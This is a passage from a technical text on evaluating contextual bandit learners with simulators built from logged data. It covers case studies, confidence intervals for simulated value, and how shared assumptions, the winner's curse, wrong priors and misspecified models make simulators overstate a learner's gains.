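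A log records only one trial, but a simulator can repeat the trial thousands of times, so the spread between runs is worth reporting as well as the average. Chapelle and Li found that a version of Thompson sampling that draws from a narrower distribution, and so explores less, often had lower average regret than the standard version but very large regret in some runs. Variation between runs can also persist in large trials. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) show that, in simple settings where the environment departs from the usual idealised assumptions, common estimates of a treatment's effect are positive in a constant fraction of repeated trials and negative in another, however many people take part. This happens because learners such as epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling can end up with different policies each time.

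How large an improvement looks depends on the baseline. In the advertising simulation, the oracle made it possible to compute regret, which was 31.95% for choosing ads at random and 3.72% for the best version of Thompson sampling. But a greedy learner that never explored on purpose had a regret of 5.00%, so learning without deliberate exploration accounted for most of the improvement over random choice. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing contexts led the greedy learner to explore somewhat anyway.

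### Where the true outcomes come from

Step 3 needs a source for the "true" click rates. There are five common ones.

| Source of the true outcomes | What is real | What the builder assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the learner's own prior | Nothing, except perhaps the contexts | The learner's belief model has the right form, and its prior describes how much actions differ |
| A fitted parametric model | The contexts and the data behind the fit | The model's form holds for every context and action, including those the log rarely covers |
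| Observed rates per cell | The rates | Cases in a cell are alike, and nothing unrecorded influenced both action and outcome |
| Classification data with every label known | The contexts and labels | Picking the right label resembles the real decision |
| Resampled logged users | The contexts, their order and the unexplained variation in outcomes | A fitted effect of each action, and the same unexplained variation whichever action is taken |

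Drawing the true click rates from the learner's prior is the least realistic option. Suppose a Thompson sampling learner starts with a uniform prior, with every click rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and the simulator draws the banners' rates from the same distribution. Two banners then differ by 33 points on average, and by 6 points or less in only 12% of draws. On the real site every gap is 6 points, so the simulated problem is usually much easier. Chapelle and Li's simulation of delays comes close to this design, drawing each item's success rate from a beta distribution centred on 50% while the learner's prior was uniform. Drawing rates from the prior is useful for finding bugs and for checking that a learner works when its prior is correct.

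Chapelle and Li built their advertising simulator from a fitted parametric model. They fitted a logistic regression to real clicks, perturbed its weights, and generated a click on an ad with probability

$$P(\text{click} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w^{*\top}x}},$$

where $x$ describes the visitor, page and ad, and $w^*$ is the perturbed set of weights. Every learner they compared also fitted a logistic regression to the same features. The simulated clicks therefore came from exactly the model family that the learners assumed, and each learner only had to find the weights.

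In the simulator, the learner's 95% intervals for the click rate contained the true rate 95.1% of the time. The approximation to the learner's uncertainty therefore worked there, even though it ignored correlations between millions of weights. The intervals could still be wrong for real visitors, whose clicks need not follow a logistic regression. The simulator also compares the learners only under conditions where all of their models are correct, which tends to make them look better.

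*Sales Channel Optimization via Simulations Based on Observational Data with Delayed Rewards* (2022) describes how LinkedIn simulated the choice among three channels for approaching potential customers, from automated online contact to personal contact with a representative. The company grouped more than 200,000 past accounts into clusters with similar features and gave each combination of cluster and channel the conversion rate seen in the data. It drew the delay before each outcome from the delays recorded for that channel and outcome, which ranged from tens of days for online contact to as much as a year for personal contact.

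LinUCB converted more accounts in this simulator than the company's existing rule, but the size of the gain depended on the rates the builders assumed. With the observed rates, the interval for the gain was 18.5% to 25.5%. When the builders drew the rates at random from a range suggested by the data, it was 34.2% to 47.0%.

The observed rates may also be biased, because LinkedIn's rule assigned channels according to features of the account. Within a cluster, the accounts sent to a representative may have differed from those contacted online, so part of the difference between their conversion rates may be due to the accounts rather than the channel. A simulator built from the banner log with one cell per banner would have the same problem, and would reward every learner for settling on A.

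The *Bake-off* by Bietti and colleagues uses classification data, which avoid both modelling and confounding because the dataset contains the right answer for every case. Nobody chose the relation between context and reward to suit a learner, so these data are a harder test than a fitted model from the same family as the learner's.

The main weakness is that labels are much less noisy than most real outcomes. In a classification problem, the right action always succeeds. On the banner site, even the best banner gets a click only about one time in ten, so a learner needs far more cases to recognise it. Replacing some outcomes with coin tosses, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared estimators, makes the data noisier, but the builder has to choose how much noise to add.

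### The HeartSteps test bed

Before deploying the learner in the second version of the HeartSteps app, Liao and colleagues tested it in a simulator that resampled users logged in the first trial. In that trial, 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app sent an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.30. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes.

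The first trial had to supply both the learner's starting beliefs and the environment for testing it. Using the same participants for both would have meant testing the learner on data that had already shaped its prior. Liao and colleagues therefore divided the participants into three groups, using two to set up the learner and the third to test it. They did this three times, so each participant was in the test group once.

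Liao and colleagues used the two set-up groups to choose the prior, the noise variance and two tuning parameters. The prior and the noise variance came from a regression over all participants in those groups. If a feature's effect was statistically significant, the prior mean was the estimated effect and the prior standard deviation was the spread of the estimates from separate regressions for each participant. Otherwise the mean was zero and the standard deviation was half that spread. To choose the tuning parameters, they ran the learner in a simulator built from the same groups and kept the values with the highest total reward. One parameter sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards, and the other sets how quickly it revises its estimate of them.

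They then built a test environment for each participant in the third group:

1. Take the participant's recorded contexts, in order, with the times when the app could not send anything.
2. Fit a regression to that participant's own data and keep the residuals, the part of each reward that the regression does not explain.
3. Extend the 42 days to 90, the length of the planned trial, by appending randomly chosen days. This gives 450 decision times.
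4. At each decision time, let the learner choose whether to send a suggestion.
5. Compute the reward from a linear formula fitted to the test group, with an added effect if the learner sent a suggestion, and add the participant's residual for that time.
6. Update the "dosage", a running total of recent suggestions that decays by 5% at each step and influences later rewards.

Step 6 goes beyond a bandit problem because it lets today's suggestion make tomorrow's less effective. The first trial had indicated that this happens.

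Liao and colleagues ran the learner 96 times for each participant and compared it with a standard Thompson sampling learner that had the same features, method of forming its prior and limits on its probabilities. The new learner had a higher average total reward for 29 of the 37 participants. The average gain was about 30 over 450 decision times, or 0.07 per decision on the logarithmic scale, which means roughly 7% more steps.

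They concluded that their design had succeeded both in accounting for the delayed effect of suggestions and in protecting the learner against a wrong model of how active people are without suggestions. The simulation supports the first conclusion better than the second. In the test environment, activity without suggestions was a linear function of the same features that the standard learner used, plus the residuals. The standard learner's model of the immediate reward therefore had the right form, and most of the gain probably came from accounting for the delayed effect.

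Splitting the participants kept the test group's data out of the prior, the noise variance and the tuning, but the features were chosen using data from the whole first trial. Tuning gave the same value for the first parameter in all three rounds, but gave 0.5, 0.75 and 0.1 for the second, so data from about 25 people were not enough to determine it.

The pilot of the second trial then revealed problems that the simulator had not shown. One of the first eight participants did not respond to suggestions, yet the learner kept sending them with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Another responded strongly at first and then less, but the learner took about six days to start reducing its probabilities. Everyone in a simulated test group shared the same fitted effects, so the simulator contained no participant who was unresponsive from the start. Anyone building a similar simulator could give each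 simulated user their own effect, including zero for some.

### A matched simulator from Itaú

Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), at the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, study whether a company can use data from an ordinary A/B test to decide if a learner is worth deploying. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, they first train several learners on one part of the A/B test data and use DR on the rest to estimate the value of the resulting rules. They then run the trained learners in a simulator.

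This experiment used simulated data, so the true success probabilities were known. In one setting, customers fell into three categories. The treatment raised the success rate from 10% to 80% in the first, made no difference in the second and lowered it from 80% to 10% in the third. In other settings, the probabilities followed a straight line, a wave or a combination of both over one or two continuous features. The last setting had no features. Each simulated A/B test had 3,000 cases, which got the treatment or the control with equal probability.

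The simulator in the second stage used the same probabilities that had generated the A/B test. Each learner started with what it had learned from the test data and then made 500 decisions. Alves and colleagues planned 100 repetitions of each run. The comparison included an oracle, a uniformly random policy, and two fixed policies, always treating and never treating.

In the setting with three categories, all four learners succeeded about 70% of the time, as did the oracle, against 47% for either fixed choice. Without features, all the learners succeeded about 60% of the time and could not beat the better fixed choice. This agrees with the first stage, where the DR estimates also showed a benefit from learners only when the best action varied between customers.

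Alves and colleagues call the simulator a "controlled best-case benchmark" and say that it does not establish robustness to a wrong outcome model, a change in the mix of customers or drift over time. The design favours the learners in two other ways. They started with 3,000 cases from the same world, so the 500 decisions include few of the poor choices a learner makes early on. The effects of 70 points are also far larger than a typical company could expect, and a customer base with 2-point effects would be a much harder test.

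One result also shows why it matters how a simulation is scored. In a setting with two features, epsilon-greedy succeeded 72.0% of the time and the oracle only 67.8%, although no policy can beat the oracle on average. Over 100 runs, the gap would be about 14 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. But every total in that part of the table is a whole number of successes, as it would be for a single run of 500 decisions, where the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Ranking the learners by regret, which uses the known probabilities instead of the simulated successes, gives a different order, with epsilon-greedy the worst of the four.

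### Putting a confidence interval on a simulated value

The evaluator can make the standard error of the average as small as they like by simulating more runs, so the average can look very precise. But the simulator's click rates are estimated from a limited log, and a slightly different log would have given a different average.

Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, present a method that takes this into account, called Bandit Simulation for Inference (BSI). It applies to bandit problems without contexts. Each action $a$ has a reward distribution with an unknown parameter $\lambda_a$, such as a click rate, and $\lambda$ stands for all the parameters together. The learner's value over $T$ rounds is then a function $f_T(\lambda, \pi)$ of the parameters and the learner $\pi$. The method has four steps:

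1. Estimate the parameters from the log. Call the estimates $\hat\lambda$.
2. Run the learner many times in an environment with those parameters, and average the rewards. This gives the estimated value $f_T(\hat\lambda, \pi)$. In their experiments, Praharaj and colleagues used 20,000 runs.
3. From the same runs, estimate how much the value would change if each parameter were slightly higher or lower.
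4. Combine these sensitivities with the uncertainty in the parameters to get a confidence interval.

The third step might seem to require running the simulation again with slightly different parameters, but it doesn't. For outcomes that are either success or failure, where $\mu_a$ is the success rate of action $a$, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{\partial f_T}{\partial \mu_a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a]}{T} + \frac{1}{T\,\mu_a(1-\mu_a)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,A_t=a}(R_t-\mu_a)\,G_t\Big],$$

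where $A_t$ and $R_t$ are the action and reward in round $t$, $N_a$ is the number of rounds in which the learner picks action $a$, and $G_t$ is the total reward it earns after round $t$.

The first part of the formula, $\mathbb{E}[N_a]/T$, is the direct effect. If A's click rate rises by one point, every round in which the learner shows A gains one point, so this part is the average share of rounds in which the learner picks the action. The second part is the effect on learning, which measures whether the learner earns more later when the action happens to succeed now. If so, a higher success rate would also improve the learner's later choices.

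Both parts use only the actions and rewards from the simulated runs, so the evaluator must be able to run the learner but doesn't need to know how it works. The method applies even to learners that switch abruptly between actions. The average over all possible runs still changes smoothly with the success rates, because a small change in a rate makes only a small change in the probability of each history.

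### The variance formula

If a fixed random policy collected the log and the log has $n$ cases, the variance of the estimated value is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f_T(\lambda,\pi)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla f_T(\lambda,\pi).$$

Here $\nabla f_T$ is the list of sensitivities, and $\Sigma/n$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters. The 95% interval is the estimated value plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this expression, with estimates in place of the unknown quantities. For success-or-failure outcomes, the estimated rates are independent in large samples, and the formula becomes a simple sum:

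$$\text{Var} \approx \sum_a \left(\frac{\partial f_T}{\partial \mu_a}\right)^2 \frac{\mu_a(1-\mu_a)}{n\,\pi_0(a)}.$$

The fraction is the variance of the estimated success rate of action $a$, which the logging policy chose about $n\,\pi_0(a)$ times. The uncertainty in each rate is therefore weighted by how much the learner's value depends on that rate.

The rule "always action 1" gives a familiar result. Such a rule never reacts to outcomes, so the reward in one round is independent of all later rewards, and the second part of the sensitivity averages zero. The first part is 1 for action 1, which the rule picks in every round, and 0 for the other actions. Only one term remains in the sum, and with $n_1$ for the number of logged cases that received action 1, the interval is

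$$\hat\mu_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1)}{n_1}}.$$

This is the ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. If 400 of the 5,000 visitors who saw A in a coin-flip log clicked, the interval runs from 7.2% to 8.8%, whatever the horizon.

A learner's sensitivities lie between those of the actions it might pick. New visitors click on A 4% of the time and on B 10% of the time, and a coin-flip log has 2,500 of them for each banner. A learner that sees only new visitors flips a coin for the first 1,000, then shows the banner that did better to another 1,000. Its value is 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 10% = 8.5%. It almost never settles on the wrong banner, so the effect on learning is negligible and the sensitivities are the shares of visitors who see each banner, 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

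The estimated click rates have standard errors of 0.39 points for A and 0.60 for B. The standard error of the value is therefore $\sqrt{(0.25 \times 0.39)^2 + (0.75 \times 0.60)^2}$, or 0.46 points, and the interval runs from 7.6% to 9.4%. This interval is for the learner's value, which is an average over all possible runs. The click rate in a single deployment would vary around that value by about another 0.6 points.

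The same approach gives an interval for the learner's gain over a baseline, using the learner's sensitivities minus the baseline's. Choosing between A and B by coin flip has a value of 7% and a sensitivity of 0.5 to each rate, so the differences are −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B. The learner's gain is 1.5 points, with a margin of 0.35 points. The margin is narrow because both values depend on the same estimated rates, so errors in those rates partly cancel.

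If a learner collected the log, the calculation is harder because the accuracy of the estimated rates depends on chance events during the run. For this case, Praharaj and colleagues weight each logged outcome by one over the square root of its propensity, and require the learner to give every action at least a minimum probability. They compute a joint confidence region for all the parameters and use the range of the value within that region as the interval. With three success-or-failure actions, a 90% interval is about one and a half times as wide as the simple formula's, and the factor grows with the number of parameters.

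### How often the intervals were right

An interval's coverage is the proportion of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, which should be 90% for a 90% interval. Praharaj and colleagues measured coverage by simulating 1,000 logs for each setting, computing an interval from each log, and checking whether it contained the learner's true value. They found the true value by running the learner many times in the environment that generated the logs.

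In the main experiments, epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling chose among three actions for 500 rounds. One environment had success rates of 35%, 50% and 60%, and another had normally distributed rewards. The log came either from the same learner or from uniformly random choices. BSI had reliable coverage throughout. A version for adaptive logs that leaves out the extra width also had reliable coverage, although the theory does not apply to it.

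The alternatives were IPS, DR, two methods designed for adaptive logs, and a standard interval that treats the rewards in a run as independent. In many cases, their intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Most of these methods assume that the policy under evaluation is a fixed rule, so their theory did not cover this use. When the log comes from the learner itself, every importance weight is 1, and IPS is just the average reward in that run. Its interval reflects the noise within the run but not the possibility that another run would have settled on a different action. BSI's intervals were generally wider than the others, but about the same width when the log came from random choices.

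BSI needs a distribution from which to draw simulated rewards. When the real distribution is unknown, Praharaj and colleagues use a normal distribution with the same mean. They prove that the resulting error in the value is at most $2/T$ times the learner's worst-case total regret in environments with those means. This bound becomes small over a long horizon if the learner reliably finds the best action. In their experiments, they did not widen the intervals to allow for this error, but coverage was still good when the true rewards were far from normally distributed, lying between 0 and 1 with most near the two ends.

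The experiment closest to a real application used a trial of automated phone surveys in Uganda. People who answered were offered no incentive (63.4% cooperated), a promise of free airtime (76.6%) or a chance to win airtime in a lottery (72.2%). Praharaj and colleagues simulated logs of 250 people, each assigned at random to one of the three options, and used them to estimate how Thompson sampling would perform over another 250 people. BSI's 90% and 95% intervals both had the right coverage, while the intervals from all the alternatives had coverage that was too low.

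Only the three rates came from the trial. The simulated people responded independently with those exact probabilities, as BSI assumes. The experiment therefore shows that 250 cases can be enough for the method's large-sample approximation, but it does not test whether real respondents behave this way.

### What Bandit Simulation for Inference assumes

For success-or-failure outcomes, the form of the distribution can't be wrong, since a single rate describes it completely. The assumptions that can fail are the ones about where the outcomes come from:

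- Outcomes are independent draws, and each action's success rate stays the same throughout the log and the planned deployment.
- The learner does not use contexts. Praharaj and colleagues think an extension to contexts is possible but have not developed one.
- The logging policy is known and gave every action a real chance, so that the log contains data on everything the learner might pick.
- The log is large enough for the estimated rates to be approximately normal.

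The method can simulate any horizon, but the longer the horizon, the more the result depends on the first assumption.

These assumptions fail in the original banner log. BSI does not account for the kind of visitor, so its interval for "show A to everyone" would be the same as the direct method's with the crude model, and would exclude the true value of 8%. The interval covers uncertainty about the click rates in the simulator, but not the possibility that the simulator's structure is wrong. Neither more simulated runs nor a longer log of the same kind would bring it closer to the true value.

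## Why a simulator that shares the learner's assumptions flatters it

A learner's mistakes do not show up in a simulator that contains the same mistakes. A simulator built on the assumptions in the learner's belief model tends to overestimate the learner's reward and rank it too high against rivals that make other assumptions. Either error can occur without the other. A simulator that overestimates every learner's reward by the same amount still identifies the best one, while one that forecasts a learner's reward correctly can still underestimate a better rival and rank it lower.

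### The model's error on the chosen actions

Let $\hat\mu(x,a)$ be the average outcome that the simulator assigns to action $a$ in context $x$, $\mu(x,a)$ the true average, and $R(x,a) = \hat\mu(x,a) - \mu(x,a)$ the error. If a fixed rule runs in the simulator, its simulated value exceeds its true value by

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,R(x,a).$$

Simulating a fixed rule computes the direct method's estimate, only more slowly, so this is the direct method's bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) bases its criticism of model-based evaluation on the same expression.

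For a learner there is a second term, because the learner sees different outcomes in the simulator and in deployment and so makes different choices:

$$\hat V_T - V_T = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_t R(X_t,A_t)\Big] + \frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_t \mu(X_t,A_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t \mu(X_t,A_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The first part is the model's average error on the actions the learner picks in the simulator. The second is the true worth of those actions minus the true worth of the actions it would pick in deployment. The second part is positive if, for example, the simulator has too little noise, so the learner finds good actions sooner than it would in deployment.

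It is tempting to hope that errors in $\hat\mu$ cancel, since some are positive and some negative. They would if the choice of action had nothing to do with the errors. But suppose a rule picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat\mu$ in each context, while $a^*$ is truly the best. Then

$$R(x,\hat a) - R(x,a^*) = \big[\hat\mu(x,\hat a) - \hat\mu(x,a^*)\big] + \big[\mu(x,a^*) - \mu(x,\hat a)\big] \ge 0.$$

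Neither bracket can be negative, because $\hat a$ has the highest prediction and $a^*$ the highest true average. So the error on the chosen action is at least as large as the error on the best one. If the error on the best action averages zero, the forecast is too high on average whenever the rule sometimes picks a worse action. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee an overestimate, because the forecast can still be too low if the model badly underestimates the best action.

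The same choice causes the ranking error. In a simulator whose average rewards are $\hat\mu$, no rule can beat the one that maximises $\hat\mu$. A learner whose belief model can represent $\hat\mu$ will find that rule given enough rounds and exploration. Learners with a different model can at best match it, however well they would do on the real problem.

### Noise in the estimated rates

Noise alone can produce an overestimate. Suppose a site shows ten new banners to 1,000 visitors each, and every banner has a true click rate of 5%. Each observed rate has a standard error of 0.69 points. The highest of the ten observed rates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 6.1%. In a simulator built from these rates, a learner that finds this banner appears to raise the click rate by about 21%, when the true gain is zero.

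This is the winner's curse, applied to choosing an action instead of a rule. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by uncertain estimates of their value. With 100 equal banners the best observed rate would average 6.7%, and with ten banners and 10,000 visitors each it would average 5.3%. In simulations, the curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If one banner's true rate were 8% and the others' were 5%, it would nearly always win, and its estimated rate would be about right.

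For a fixed rule, a fresh sample removes this error. If the site picks the winning banner and then shows it to another 1,000 visitors, it will get 5% on average. A fresh sample does not remove the error for a learner in a simulator, because the learner chooses its actions inside the simulator. Even if an evaluator builds the simulator from a second sample that the learner has never seen, the learner will find whichever banner has the highest rate there, and the highest of ten noisy rates averages 6.1% in the second sample too.

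### A context that both leave out

The winner's curse from noise fades as the log grows, but the bias from an omission that the learner and the simulator share does not. An evaluator who ignores visitor type would build a simulator from the two misleading averages in the original banner log, 10.4% for A and 9.2% for B. In that simulator, a learner that also ignores visitor type settles on A and earns 10.4%, 0.6 points more than the log's 9.8%. When deployed, it earns 8%, 1.8 points less than the log's rate.

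The same simulator also ranks learners in the wrong order. For example, two learners might each choose banners by coin flip for the first 1,000 of 10,000 visitors. One then settles on a single banner for everyone, while the other settles on a banner for each kind of visitor.

| | Simulator that ignores visitor type | Real site |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that ignores visitor type | 10.06% | 8.0% |
| Learner that distinguishes visitor types | 9.99% | 10.7% |

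In the simulator, visitor type has no effect on clicks, so distinguishing the types only splits the coin-flip data into smaller groups. As a result, the second learner picks the better banner about 67% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. The forecasts therefore slightly favor the first learner, which earns 2.7 points less in reality. More simulated runs would make the difference between the forecasts more certain, but it would still favor the wrong learner. A simulator with a separate click rate for each combination of banner and visitor type would have forecast both real values correctly.

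### When the learner's assumptions are right

Smith and Winkler recommend putting a prior on the options' true values, updating it with the data, and ranking the options by their posterior means instead of the raw estimates. If the prior and the likelihood (the assumed distribution of the data given the true values) are both right, the posterior mean of the chosen option is unbiased, even though the option was chosen for looking best.

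The reason is short. The posterior mean $m_a(D)$ is by definition the average true value of option $a$ among all the cases that would produce the data $D$. The choice $\hat a$ depends only on $D$, so once $D$ is known, the choice adds no further information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{\hat a} \mid D\big] = m_{\hat a}(D).$$

Suppose the true click rates of new banners vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the site again tests ten banners on 1,000 visitors each. The best observed rate averages 6.3%, but the true rate of that banner averages about 5.5%. An analyst who knows how much banners vary would shrink each observed rate about two-thirds of the way towards 5%, so the winner's posterior mean would average 5.5%, matching its average true rate. An analyst with a uniform prior would get 6.4%, slightly above the observed rate, because that prior has a mean of 50%.

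Shrinking the rates in this way before putting them in a simulator is therefore a sensible correction for noise, as long as the prior comes from data on how much past actions differed. The Bayesian result holds on average over worlds drawn from the prior, whatever the prior is, so it does not show that the prior is right. If a simulator draws its true rates from the learner's own prior, the learner's forecasts will always appear unbiased, because the prior is correct by construction.

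Bayes regret is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) points out that it is zero if the prior puts all its weight on one version of the world. For example, a learner that is certain from the start that banner B is best always shows B, and B is the best in every world drawn from its prior. More generally, a known upper bound on the Bayes regret of Thompson sampling shrinks as the prior becomes more certain about which action is best. In a simulator that draws its problems from the learner's prior, more confidence tends to produce a better score, whether or not the confidence is justified.

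Russo and colleagues also drew simulated items from the distribution their learners started with. In their comparison, a learner recommends lists of 100 items out of 1,000 and sees which item, if any, the user clicks. They drew each item's appeal from a Beta(1, 40) distribution, with a mean of about 2.4%, and started both Thompson sampling and a version of UCB from that distribution. Over 20,000 rounds and 1,000 simulated problems, average regret was 72 for Thompson sampling, 1,223 for UCB1, and 115 for UCB with its exploration margin tuned to the problem. They attribute much of the gap to UCB's excessive optimism, since it in effect assumes that every item in a list is as appealing as the data allow. That explanation does not depend on the prior, but the test doesn't show how much of Thompson sampling's lead over the tuned UCB would remain if the prior did not match the items.

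### What a wrong prior costs

Thompson sampling also has guarantees that do not require a correct prior, but they do not hold for every prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that the standard ones rely on diffuse priors, which make the learner try every action often enough. If the prior puts too little probability on the best action being best, the learner may hardly try it.

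Liu and Li measure this in a small problem with two actions and two candidate models. Action 2 succeeds half the time under both models. Action 1 succeeds slightly more often than that under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. A learner that favours the false model therefore takes action 2 and learns nothing about which model is true. If the prior gives the true model probability $p$, the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. Lowering that probability from 10% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about ten.

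In a more extreme example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the loss per round never shrinks. Safe actions succeed half the time, and risky ones might succeed three-quarters of the time. The learner's prior gives each risky action only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With ten risky actions and 1,000 rounds, the probability that Thompson sampling ever tries one is at most 1%. If one of them is good and the learner never tries it, the learner loses an average of a quarter of a success per round. A simulator that draws its problems from the same prior would include a good risky action in only about one of every 100,000 runs, so it would show almost no loss.

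Small errors in the prior matter less over short runs. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling with a wrong prior to Thompson sampling with the right one. Over $H$ rounds, the two total rewards differ by at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \text{TV} \cdot B,$$

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average outcomes of two actions. No learner can lose more than $HB$ in total, so the bound is informative only if $H \cdot \text{TV}$ is below one half. For priors that differ by 1%, that means runs of fewer than 50 rounds, such as a news site making a few recommendations to a new user. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in the worst case the bound cannot be improved by more than a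 constant factor.

### When no version of the model is right

A misspecified model rules out the true process, while a wrong prior can still allow for it. Guo and Xu give three reasons why misspecified models are common: nobody knows the true process, relevant features go unrecorded, and practitioners deliberately choose simple models to stabilise learning.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) examines how Thompson sampling behaves when it chooses between two wrong models. One application is pricing. Suppose a shop's average sales at price $p$ are $15 - 2p$. The shop assumes that raising the price by one unit reduces sales by only one, and is unsure whether average sales are $12 - p$ or $8 - p$. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second.

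- At a price of 6, the shop sells 3 units. The models predict 6 and 2, so the data favour the second model, which recommends a price of 4.
- At a price of 4, the shop sells 7 units. The models predict 8 and 4, so the data favour the first model, which recommends a price of 6.

Each price produces evidence for the model under which the other price is best, so Thompson sampling switches between them forever. With these numbers, it charges each price half the time and earns an average of 23 per round, whereas always charging 4 would earn 28. Dai and colleagues show that the opposite mistake, overestimating how strongly customers react to price, can make the shop settle permanently on one price, possibly the wrong one. Neither problem would appear in a simulator that generated sales from one of the shop's two models, where the learner would settle on the best price within a few rounds.

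The assumed noise can be wrong too. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study learners designed to have the lowest possible regret for a particular reward distribution, including Thompson sampling and a version of UCB called KL-UCB. Suppose there are two actions with normally distributed rewards, and the learner assumes a variance of $\sigma^2$. If that is correct, the expected number of times it takes the worse action grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If the true variance $\sigma_0^2$ is larger, that number grows at least roughly as

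$$T^{\,1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

When the true variance is twice the assumed variance, this is about $\sqrt{T}$. Typically, the better action does poorly in its first few trials, and the learner rarely tries it again because it treats those results as more informative than they are.

Even if the learner assumes the correct variance, its regret can grow faster when successive outcomes of the same action are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{2/3}$. A simulator that draws independent outcomes with the assumed variance would show neither this effect nor the effect of a wrong variance.

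Such a simulator would also favour the fragile learner over a more cautious one. Fan and Glynn protect UCB by making it explore more. This raises its regret by a constant factor when the assumptions are right, but makes very large regret less likely when they are wrong. The assumptions are always right in the simulator, so the evaluator sees the added regret without most of the benefit.

### A straight line fitted to a peaked curve

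Bastani and colleagues group the usual justifications for evaluating a policy with a reward model into four kinds: the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated; the logged actions were assigned at random; the model family is rich enough to contain the true model; and the analyst used separate samples to choose the policy and to evaluate it. They then construct two examples in which these justifications hold and the forecast gain is still false.

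In the first example, the action is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, such as a drug dose. The benefit rises in proportion to the dose, reaches its maximum at $t_0$, and then falls in a straight line to zero at the highest dose. The log assigns doses uniformly at random, has no noise and is unlimited in size. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope by least squares is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1+t_0}{2}\,y_{\max}.$$

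When the benefit peaks at a dose of 0.9, the line's slope is 0.95 of the maximum benefit. The line rises all the way, so the model picks a dose of 1, where it predicts 0.95 of the maximum benefit but the true benefit is zero. The mean squared error is only 0.03 of the squared maximum, because the line is badly wrong only for the highest tenth of doses.

Random assignment holds here, and sample splitting changes nothing, since two unlimited samples give the same line. Higher accuracy doesn't prevent overestimation either. With the peak at 0.9, the line explains only 61% of the variance in benefit, and a calibration check would expose the problem because, in the highest tenth of predictions, the average prediction is 0.90 and the average benefit is 0.50. With the peak at 0.99, the line explains 96% of the variance, and the two averages are 0.945 and 0.909, which most analysts would accept.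 But where the model predicts 0.995, the actual benefit is still zero, so the more accurate model overestimates the benefit there by more.

The simulator can also reverse the ranking of two learners. Suppose one learner models benefit as a straight line through the origin. Whatever slope it estimates or draws, it picks a dose of 0 or 1, and both have a true benefit of zero. A second learner divides the doses into ten equal bands, learns the average benefit of each, and picks doses at random within the best one. If the true benefit peaks at a dose of 0.9, the simulator built from the fitted line gives the first learner a long-run average benefit of 0.95 and the second 0.90. Their true averages are 0 and 0.94.

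Benefits rarely collapse as suddenly as in this example. Bastani and colleagues say they needed the sudden drop only because the example has a single variable. With many features, a simple model will overestimate the benefit for some combinations of context and action and underestimate it for others, and optimisation favours the ones it overestimates.

### A rare action and a penalised regression

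A richer model does not always prevent a false gain. In the second example, the model has every term it needs, and a false gain still appears.

Each case has one characteristic $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and receives one of two actions, $t = 0$ or $t = 1$. Think of $x$ as a patient's general health and the actions as two drugs that work equally well. The true outcome is $bx$ plus noise, so healthier patients do better and the drug makes no difference. The analyst fits

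$$\beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3\,tx,$$

which contains the truth, with $\beta_2 = b$ and the other two coefficients at zero. The log comes from random assignment with known probabilities, but nearly everyone received drug 1. For those patients $x$ and $tx$ are the same number, so the log fixes the sum $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = b$ accurately but contains little information on how to divide it.

The analyst uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients to keep the estimates stable. The penalty is smallest when the two coefficients are equal, so each comes out near $b/2$. The model then predicts $bx$ under drug 1, which is correct, and $bx/2$ under drug 0, which is wrong. For patients in poor health, whose $x$ is negative, drug 0 appears to halve the harm. The best rule according to the model gives drug 0 to those patients and drug 1 to the rest,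 and its promised gain over the current practice is

$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.20\,b.$$

The true gain is zero. If 1% of patients received drug 0, this mistake adds only $0.0025\,b^2$ to the model's mean squared error, which is 0.25% of the variation that health explains.

Splitting the sample does not help, because each half leads to the same even division of $b$. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the log grows, the model's error on logged cases can go to zero and its estimates can become perfectly stable while the predicted gain stays above about $0.13\,b$.

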